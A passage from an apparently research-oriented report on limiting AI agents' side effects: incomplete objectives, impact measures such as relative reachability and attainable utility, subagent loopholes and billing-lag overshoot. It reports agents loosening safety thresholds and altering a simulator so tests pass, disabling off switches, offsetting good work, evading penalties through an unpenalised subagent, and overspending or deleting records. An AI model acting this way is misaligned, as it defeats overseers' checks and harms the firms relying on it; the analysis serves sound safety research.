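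In the four-attribute example, η is 10, the same total the agent reached when its objective counted only A. How close an agent's total comes to 10 depends on how wrong its weights are. If the objective counts A twice as heavily as each of the other attributes, the agent reaches 18.90, close to the best possible total of 20. If it counts A ten times as heavily, the total falls to 12.81.

Limits can also fail because whoever writes them has to choose the levels as well as the variables. Suppose the firm lists B, C and D, but sets each floor at 1 instead of 5. An agent maximising A gets it to 9.85, for a total of 12.85. This is worse than the 13.66 the firm gets by protecting only B, with a floor of 5.

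Testing can also miss a harmful objective that agrees with human judgment in almost every case. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches, which can be set in four combinations. Its objective agrees with human judgment on three of them but gives the highest score to the one in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 combinations, so an objective could be right about more than 99.9999% of them and still make the agent prefer a crash.

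Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these results show that harmful objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. For worlds that vary continuously, they build a harmful objective by copying human values almost everywhere and adding a narrow spike in value at the worst state. They consider this objective unnatural, and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Their restaurant example is more worrying in practice, since people often get the relative importance of two goals wrong.

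### How much information would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent to make its objective safe. They study objectives that score only the outcome and ignore the actions that led to it. In their setup, the designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent knows how its environment works and chooses whatever behaviour scores best.

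They define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two alternatives. One is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, such as a robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal, which might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if its average true value falls below a threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

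Their example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve as the risk of a serious blackout grows. An outcome-level limit on the number of outages would not help, because the agent would meet it while eroding the grid's safety margin, which the limit does not mention.

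The designer could forbid this particular trick after discovering it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to find them all beforehand. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information the objective must contain about what the designer wants:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is roughly the value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal. (It is the average value plus half a standard deviation.) D measures how far apart these two numbers are:

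D(V, v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

A capable agent has some average chance of bringing about each specific outcome, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the agent probably can't reach a given good outcome, so the designer has to supply about 1/p good outcomes to give it alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. But the size of the bound depends on the numbers put into it. If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot of information about one's preferences, but it isn't obviously out of reach.

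The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. But anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group.

They argue that p could still be tiny, but they support this with a special case in which all the outcomes in a group are equally reachable. If a group is broad, such as "the grid runs normally with its safety margins intact", the agent can probably reach some version of it almost every time. With p close to 1, the bound in the example shrinks to about 4 bits. How well the agent can generalise from what its designer has told it therefore largely determines whether a safe objective needs an impractical amount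 of information.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also find that a limited agent can do good with an objective that would be disastrous if an unlimited agent pursued it. They give the agent credit for its score on the proxy objective, multiplied by a number λ, minus a penalty for departing from its uninformed default behaviour. An agent with λ close to zero hardly departs from that default, while one with a very large λ pursues the objective as fully as it can.

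They prove that even if the objective contains very little information about the designer's wishes, there is some objective and some λ for which the agent does better than its default. The proof requires only that some default behaviours sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the agent must have neither too much nor too little freedom to optimise.

The four-attribute example shows the same pattern. Let each attribute start at 4, for a total of 16, and suppose the agent uses the spare resources first, then takes from D, then from C, then from B. The table gives the total for agents of increasing ability:

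| Highest A the agent can reach | Total value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 7.21 | 19.21 |
| 8 | 18 |
| 9 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 10 |

Every row uses the same objective. A weak agent improves the firm, a somewhat stronger one improves it more, and the strongest leaves it much worse off than before.

The peak is hard to find. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't give its value or the size of the gain, which may be very small. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce what an agent can achieve. They suggest that updating the objective as the agent works might reduce the risk with less loss of capability.

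Their conclusion that danger comes from competence and not from incompetence also needs a qualification, because an agent with full administrative access can do serious harm by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 did so when it confused a real company with a fictional target and deleted the company's records. They argue that an agent acting at random on the power grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted, which is true if people review its changes.

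### Does capability favour limits on outcomes?

A list of permitted actions becomes a weaker limit as agents become more capable, because they can combine the actions in ways the list's author didn't consider. If the firm permits 200 kinds of operation, somebody can check each one, but there are 320 billion possible sequences of five, which is too many to check. A limit on total spending still applies to every sequence, which is a strong reason to prefer limits on outcomes as agents improve.

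But those same sequences also contain more ways to affect things the limit doesn't mention. Whether this makes harm more likely depends on whether harmful routes tend to score better than harmless ones. Suppose that 5% of the routes to a goal that stay within the limits cause unlisted harm, and that the agent picks the best-scoring route it finds:

| Routes the agent considers | Chance of harm if harm has nothing to do with the score | Chance of harm if every harmful route scores better |
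|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |

If harm is unrelated to the score, a better search doesn't make harm more likely. But the two are often connected because, as the proof of Theorem 1 shows, taking resources from something unlisted frees them for the goal. For example, skipping a security check saves time, and copying data saves money. The real figures presumably lie between the two columns, closer to the right-hand one when the limits are tight and the free routes are harmful.

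The table is based on an agent that always takes the best-scoring route, which today's agents don't do consistently. Neth notes that treating AI systems as maximisers is controversial, and Marklund and colleagues accept that a model isn't explicitly maximising anything once its training has finished. Evidence on whether newer models behave worse is mixed. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulation, while newer Anthropic models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own exercise.

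It seems best to separate what an agent could do from what it tends to do. Greater capability gives an agent more ways around a limit, but training can make it less inclined to use them. A firm that upgrades its agent should expect gaps in the agent's limits to allow more harm if something goes wrong, even if the new model behaves better on average.

### Can limits on money, computing power and time contain the harm?

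Every action takes some time and computing power, and many cost money. A limit on these resources might therefore also limit harm to things nobody listed. If an agent can take at most 2,000 actions and no single action can do more than $10 of damage, the total damage can't exceed $20,000, whatever form it takes.

The weak part of this argument is the $10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that can destroy a huge amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective. Only switching such an agent off immediately guarantees no loss. To get a better result, they assume that the agent wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an unlisted attribute goes entirely into the listed ones.

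Real agents don't satisfy this assumption. Opening the customer database to the internet cost the invented firm's agent nothing but exposed every record, and halving its budget would not have prevented that. A small budget can do great damage in several kinds of situation:

| Situation | Example | What would help more than a smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| The agent already has powerful access | Changing one setting loosens the grid's safety thresholds | Withholding that access |
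| Other people or programs spread the effect | Others install a malicious package that the agent published | Requiring approval to publish |
| Nobody can undo the effect | Customer records become public | Keeping the records out of the agent's reach |
| The agent can obtain more means | A password gives it machines that the limit doesn't count | Blocking connections to other providers |

Small budgets also add up when many firms use the same model. Neth points out that a flawed objective matters more in an AI system used across the world than in one person. If 10,000 firms each give the same model $20,000 a month, its agents together control $200 million a month. If the firms' limits all omit the same effect, all of those agents are free to cause it at the same time.

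The side effects of a limit also depend on which resource it restricts. A cap on computing power or time reduces how many routes the agent can consider and how many actions it can take, harmful or not. In the table of routes, cutting the search from 100 to 10 would lower the chance of harm from 99.4% to 40% in the worst case. A cap on money restricts harmless routes more than harmful ones, since paying is the usual way to get something with its owner's consent. A firm worried about substitution should therefore be more careful about tightening limits on spending than limits on computing power or time, although a short deadline can also lead an agent to skip safety checks.

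Limiting how fast an agent changes things can help if people use the extra time to update its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent that wastes nothing will keep improving outcomes if the principal gives it a new objective at regular intervals, containing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, and if the agent doesn't change the world so much between updates that the objective becomes a bad guide. The guarantee lasts until the most important attribute left out matters as much as those included.

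The invented firm could apply this by releasing $5,000 each week instead of $20,000 at the start of the month. After the first week, the manager might notice that the agent had saved money by cancelling security updates, and add a limit on such cancellations before releasing more money.

Neth objects that this approach requires the principal to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and that anyone who could measure all of them would hardly need an incomplete objective. The manager faces a milder version of this problem, because she only has to notice what went wrong within the week. But cancelled security updates may cause no visible trouble until somebody exploits the gap.

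## Can a limit be set on total change instead of on a list of variables?

A list of outcome variables always leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an agent that fully maximises an incomplete objective pushes everything the objective omits to its lowest level. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit change in general, using an impact measure. This is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world overall, without relying on a short list of variables. A designer can subtract the score from the agent's reward or block actions that score too high.

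### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out an early version for very powerful AI systems. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, for example, should make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world much as it was. They give the AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper bound on u, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with an even larger gain.

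Impact here means the difference between a world where the AI runs and one where it never starts. The start signal could travel through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that there is a real possibility the AI never starts. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't.

The AI compares the two worlds using millions or billions of rough variables, an approach that Armstrong and Levinstein call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values in a possible world w, the penalty is

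R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The definitions can also be loose. "The Shanghai closing figures" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in a world where the exchange no longer exists. But designers have to leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use.

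R compares probabilities, so it doesn't penalize the AI for accidents the AI couldn't foresee. Suppose the AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this changes his vote and decides a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the probabilities beforehand hardly differ.

### Are many rough variables hard to satisfy at once?

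Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become rapidly harder to find as the number of variables grows, because a harmful plan has to leave all of them roughly as expected. For example, suppose a harmful plan has a 1% chance of disturbing each variable, independently of the others. The chance that it disturbs none of them is 37% with 100 variables and 0.004% with 1,000. An AI that considered a million such plans would still find about 43 that disturb none of the 1,000 variables. With 2,000 variables, it would almost certainly find none.

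This result depends on the variables being independent. If the 1,000 variables move together in ten groups, the plan goes undetected 90% of the time. The harm also has to affect the variables. When the invented firm's agent opens the customer database to the internet, neither the air pressure in Dhaka nor the rotation of Io changes. To catch this, the firm would need variables about its customer records, so it would again have to decide what to list.

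The approach is therefore better suited to harm on a very large scale, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein designed it for. They want to make it impossible for an AI to gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. They acknowledge that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to work before an AI gains that control.

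Taken literally, the formula also has the flaw that adding variables shrinks the penalty. With many variables, every exact combination of values is extremely unlikely, whatever the AI does. Suppose 100 variables are each equally likely to be high or low, and the AI forces one of them high. Each combination with that variable high doubles in probability, from 1/2^100 to 2/2^100, and the others drop to zero. R is then only 1/2^100, although the AI completely controls one variable. With ten variables, R would be about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of combining the differences. Adding them up over all combinations and halving the total would give 0.5 with either ten or 100 variables.

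Choosing μ is also difficult. A designer could start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might still do nothing after a million steps, then become dangerous at the next, skipping safe behaviour. There may be no safe setting, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the development of AI.

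"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" explores ways to exempt the effects people want from a limit on total impact. In one example, two AIs called Alice and Bob each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss and its own coordinate will have little impact. Together, the two coordinates deflect the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

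### Compared with what?

Later work replaced the billions of variables with a comparison between two states of a simulated world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty, β · d(s; s′), from the agent's ordinary reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β scales the penalty. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, but it will avoid breaking a vase if walking around it takes only a moment.

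The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but this makes the agent responsible for every change, whoever makes it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi dish moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. In the invented firm, an agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from updating the price list.

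The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its good work. Suppose a vase is on a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists.

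Suppose an agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase and loses 2 points for each step with a deviation, in a run of 20 steps. If it rescues the vase at once and leaves it alone, it ends with 50 − 40 = 10 points. If it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back so that it breaks after three steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44 points. Krakovna and colleagues call this second strategy offsetting.

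The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive. It compares the world as it is with how it would be if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

But comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the agent is never penalized. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating two futures, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does nothing. In both, the agent does nothing after that step. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

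Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step and give a difference k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks after two steps, the penalty is 0.9² = 81% of the penalty for breaking it immediately. After 20 steps it would be only 12%, so harm that happens after a long delay still receives only a small penalty.

### Two formulas for the distance

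The simplest way to measure the distance is to ask whether the agent could get back to the baseline. But if it can't, the penalty is at its maximum whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

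The sum runs over every possible state z, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, reach(s, z) is the probability that an agent starting in s can ever get to z. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

Their worked example has two vases, both intact at first. Suppose the agent breaks vase 1:

| State z | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after it breaks vase 1 | Loss |
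|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Breaking both vases would leave only the last state reachable and raise the penalty to 0.75.

In a room with 100 vases, each one the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so each adds half as much to the relative reachability penalty as the one before. The first vase adds 0.5, the tenth adds about 0.001, and the other 90 together add less than the tenth did. The penalty distinguishes one broken vase from two, but it gives an agent that has already broken ten almost no reason to stop.

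Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the adjusted reward as

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

In this formula, r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. The agent doesn't pursue the n auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward it could expect under goal i if it took action a and then acted as well as possible. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

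If each of the 100 vases had its own auxiliary goal, worth 1 point while the vase is intact, every broken vase would add the same penalty. But somebody would then have to choose goals about vases. Turner and colleagues hoped this choice would be unnecessary, because destroying things tends to make many different goals harder to achieve.

The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. This matters for keeping agents under control. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

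### Tests in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They scored the results so that 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the behaviour the test is meant to expose. In the box test, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. Discounted relative reachability gave these results:

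| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the sushi and vase tests, agents behaved well without a penalty, and a penalty with a badly chosen baseline made them behave worse. Agents needed a penalty only in the box test. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well on all three tests when they used the stepwise inaction baseline.

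The method had a good deal of help in these tests. The agents had a perfect simulation of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty, the researchers also tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A firm worried about effects it hasn't thought of can't choose β this way.

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves around a large grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places, but the reward doesn't account for the fragile green patterns in the agent's way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, had concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

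The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, and that number became the one auxiliary goal. Nobody picked it for its meaning. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent that learned in the same way but without a penalty:

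| Task | Side effects under AUP | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 27.8% of the ordinary agent's | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A much simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the red-cell task and the task with more green patterns, but earned less reward in both. AUP's advantage was clearest when yellow cells appeared at random, so that the world kept changing by itself. There, the agent trained with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward because it wandered about erratically.

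AUP also lets an agent move crates around, because the agent can put them back. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in k steps, then for any goal worth up to 1 point per step, the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 point for a change the agent can reverse in one step, 8.8 for one that takes ten steps to reverse, and 33.3 for an irreversible change.

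Some of the findings remain puzzling. A single auxiliary goal worked well but four or eight worked poorly, whereas earlier tests in small worlds had suggested the opposite. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would do in new ones.

### From game agents to language models

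The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to penalise an agent for imagined consequences, but counts only the negative ones. Applying the same formula to a language-model agent is harder, because nobody can list every possible state of a company's email and accounts, or let an agent practise on them by taking 100,000 random steps.

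*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest attempt. It keeps AUP's structure but replaces the Q-values with scores from several other models, called overseers. Each overseer scores every action the agent is considering and a cautious default action. For each action, the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for the default. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

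Overman and Bayati also adjust λ during use. After each step they add η(ℓ − α) to it, where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η is the step size. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation therefore cancel one violation, which holds the long-run violation rate at about one in ten.

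They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Accept 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
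| Accept 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Accept 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% setting, violations fell by about 40% with no loss of reward. The observed rate also stayed close to its target in a separate coding test. But the method doesn't really measure total change, because each overseer had a subject, such as harm, honesty or fairness, that somebody had already listed as important. Separate calls to Sonnet, the model under test, judged what counted as a violation. Overman and Bayati add that their method needs a safe default action and is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

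Other researchers have kept only the idea of reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far someone can roll back their effects on the outside world. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to block actions. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores the sequence by its weakest step. A step that restores everything keeps its full weight, one that leaves a cost such as a cancellation fee gets less, and an irreversible step gets zero. The software blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

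Kang and colleagues tested the software with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, it rose for weaker models but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the strongest. They point out that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the software prevented. A person also has to write down in advance how reversible each tool is, so this method too depends on a list.

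*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to a general quantity because it estimates how much an agent can influence its environment, but it doesn't penalise that influence. None of these methods gives the invented firm a single number for the total change its agent has caused.

### Does a measure of change need a notion of value?

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 100 kg of toxic waste and another produces 300 kg of oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't give the right result, since a higher weight shuts the plant and a lower one allows the toxic waste to be released. The same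 penalty could also discourage an AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is a change too.

A defender of impact measures can reply that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. In SafeLife, an auxiliary goal that nobody chose for its meaning cut side effects by 25% to 72%, which gives this argument some support. A general penalty is therefore a reasonable precaution when nobody knows what to protect. But the penalty doesn't help an agent choose between two large changes, as the agent at the chemical plant has to.

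AUP can include values through its auxiliary goals, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them. But the designer then has to decide what matters, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP preserves the agent's own options. After the invented firm's agent opens the customer database, it can still do everything it could before, including closing the database again. AUP would therefore penalize it very little, although the customers can't get their privacy back. The firm could add an auxiliary goal about keeping the records secret, but only if it had thought of the records beforehand.

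### The baseline needs a model of the world

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If the agent's effects are measured against that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tasks like driving need a different default, such as staying on the road, but someone with expert knowledge has to write that default for each task.

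They also show that some offsetting is good. Suppose an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent should close the door. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and is not rewarded for closing it. The inaction baseline would reward closing the door, but it would also reward putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a map of causes and effects to distinguish the two cases. The agent could then undo the changes it made on the way to its goal, but not the consequences of reaching it. This works for tasks with a clear end point, but they leave open how to handle other tasks.

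Rollouts need a model that can predict what happens after each action, and even a good model can give misleading results if the rollout assumes the agent does nothing afterwards. For example, when an agent jumps, the rollout predicts a fall because the simulated agent does nothing to land properly. Simulating the agent's actual plans would avoid this but requires predicting the agent too. AUP in SafeLife needed no simulator because it learned its Q-values from experience, but this took a million steps of practice for one auxiliary goal, and a firm could hardly allow an agent that much practice on its real accounts.

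In a chaotic world, better prediction can even make the problem worse. An agent that could foresee how each of its movements would alter the weather would incur a penalty for moving at all. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare probabilities across many possible futures instead of comparing two exact ones, but they knew of no method that had put it into practice.

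Their most practical suggestion is to ask a person when an action's impact score is high, instead of applying a penalty. The score then only has to pick out unusual actions, and the person judges their value. AISI's simulation showed that this works only if somebody is there to answer.

### Passing effects through a second agent

An agent can also avoid the penalty by having another agent do the work. The forum post *Appendix* argues that, in many circumstances, an agent under an attainable-utility penalty can build a subagent that becomes very powerful without triggering the penalty.

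Suppose the invented firm's agent, running under AUP, starts a second agent that has no penalty and tells it to cut costs by any means. If the second agent doesn't affect how well the first can achieve its auxiliary goals, every Q_i stays the same and starting it incurs no penalty. The first agent then does nothing for the rest of the month. At each step AUP compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the second agent does.

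AUP partly addresses this, because a second agent that makes the first better at its auxiliary goals triggers the penalty for gaining abilities. The second agent could avoid triggering the penalty by promising to cancel out any such gain, but it isn't clear how much keeping that promise would limit it in other ways.

A different baseline partly solves this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the actual world with one in which the first agent never started. The second agent wouldn't exist in that world, so all its effects would count. But this baseline brings back the incentive to undo good work, and someone has to predict a much longer alternative history.

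Even this baseline doesn't limit what separate agents do together. Alice and Bob each count as low-impact, yet together they move an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch that offers no assurance against further problems.

For agents now in use, a firm can rely on simpler rules. It can forbid an agent to create sub-agents without permission, as OpenAI's Model Spec does, or add every sub-agent's effects to one shared total, as Docker does with spending. Both rules work only for sub-agents the firm knows about, so they would miss the kind of contact between separate agents that AISI found in its July runs. An agent can also email a person and ask for a favour. To count such effects, the firm would have to decide how much of what other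 people and agents do to include in its own agent's total.

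## What if the consequences come after the measurement?

A limit can fail even when the meter is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, because the reading or the response may come too late. The meter may be slow, as when a cloud provider reports today's charges tomorrow. Shutting the agent down may also take time, because somebody has to notice the alarm first. Or the effect may not have happened yet, as when an agent signs a contract whose payments start next year. Better equipment can shorten the first two delays, but it can't measure an effect that hasn't happened.

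### How far can spending run past the limit?

If the meter or the stop is slow, a short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose an agent can spend at most r dollars a minute, the meter shows spending as it stood m minutes ago, and all spending stops s minutes after the reading reaches a trigger level T.

1. When the reading reaches T, true spending passed T m minutes ago.
2. Spending has continued for those m minutes, and it will continue for the s minutes that the stop takes.
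3. In that time the agent can add at most r × (m + s) dollars.

Therefore

final spending ≤ T + r(m + s)

If the firm sets the trigger at the limit itself, the overshoot (the amount by which spending passes the limit) can be as large as r(m + s), the fastest rate of spending times the total lag. To keep spending within a limit L, the firm has to set the trigger that much lower:

T ≤ L − r(m + s)

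A recent accident gives a realistic value for r. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security business. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside software in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), no attacker was involved. The agent was reconciling ledgers for a financial-services company when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

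Spending $50,000 in under an hour means an average of at least $833 a minute. If the invented firm's agent spent at that rate, with a limit of $20,000, the firm would face these figures:

| Total lag | Largest overshoot if the trigger is at the limit | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $833 | $19,167 |
| 10 minutes | $8,333 | $11,667 |
| 24 minutes | $20,000 | $0 |
| 8 hours | $400,000 | None |
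| 24 hours | $1,200,000 | None |

If the lag is longer than 24 minutes, no trigger is low enough, because the agent could spend the whole budget before the meter showed any spending. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use an average rate, $833, where the formula should use the fastest rate the agent can reach.

### Billing lags and runaway bills

Billing data often lags by far more than 24 minutes. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS's cost reports can be up to 24 hours behind. AWS Budgets, which customers use to set spending alerts and automatic responses, relies on the same late data, so it responds after the money has been spent.

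InfoQ describes an agent that ran into this problem in May 2026. Its operator wanted to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run on small, cheap servers, and gave the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline. The agent rented five large machines with 48 processor cores each, plus other equipment, then repeated the setup several times. The operator found out a day later, when the charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS later reduced it to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have run the scan.

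Thieves who steal access to AI models run up the same kind of bill, and the formula doesn't depend on who is spending. InfoQ also reports that a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers took its access keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Eight hours is therefore more than enough time to run up the $400,000 in the table.

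A gradual loss can cost as much as a sudden one if nobody notices it for long enough. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker got one of METR's agents to reveal a key and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen model use at about $600,000.

| Case | Cost | Duration | Average cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
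| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | At least $833 |
| Resold access to AI models | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $2,000 |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | 1 day | $10 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | About 1 day | $5 |
| METR's stolen key | About $600,000 | About 3 weeks | $20 |

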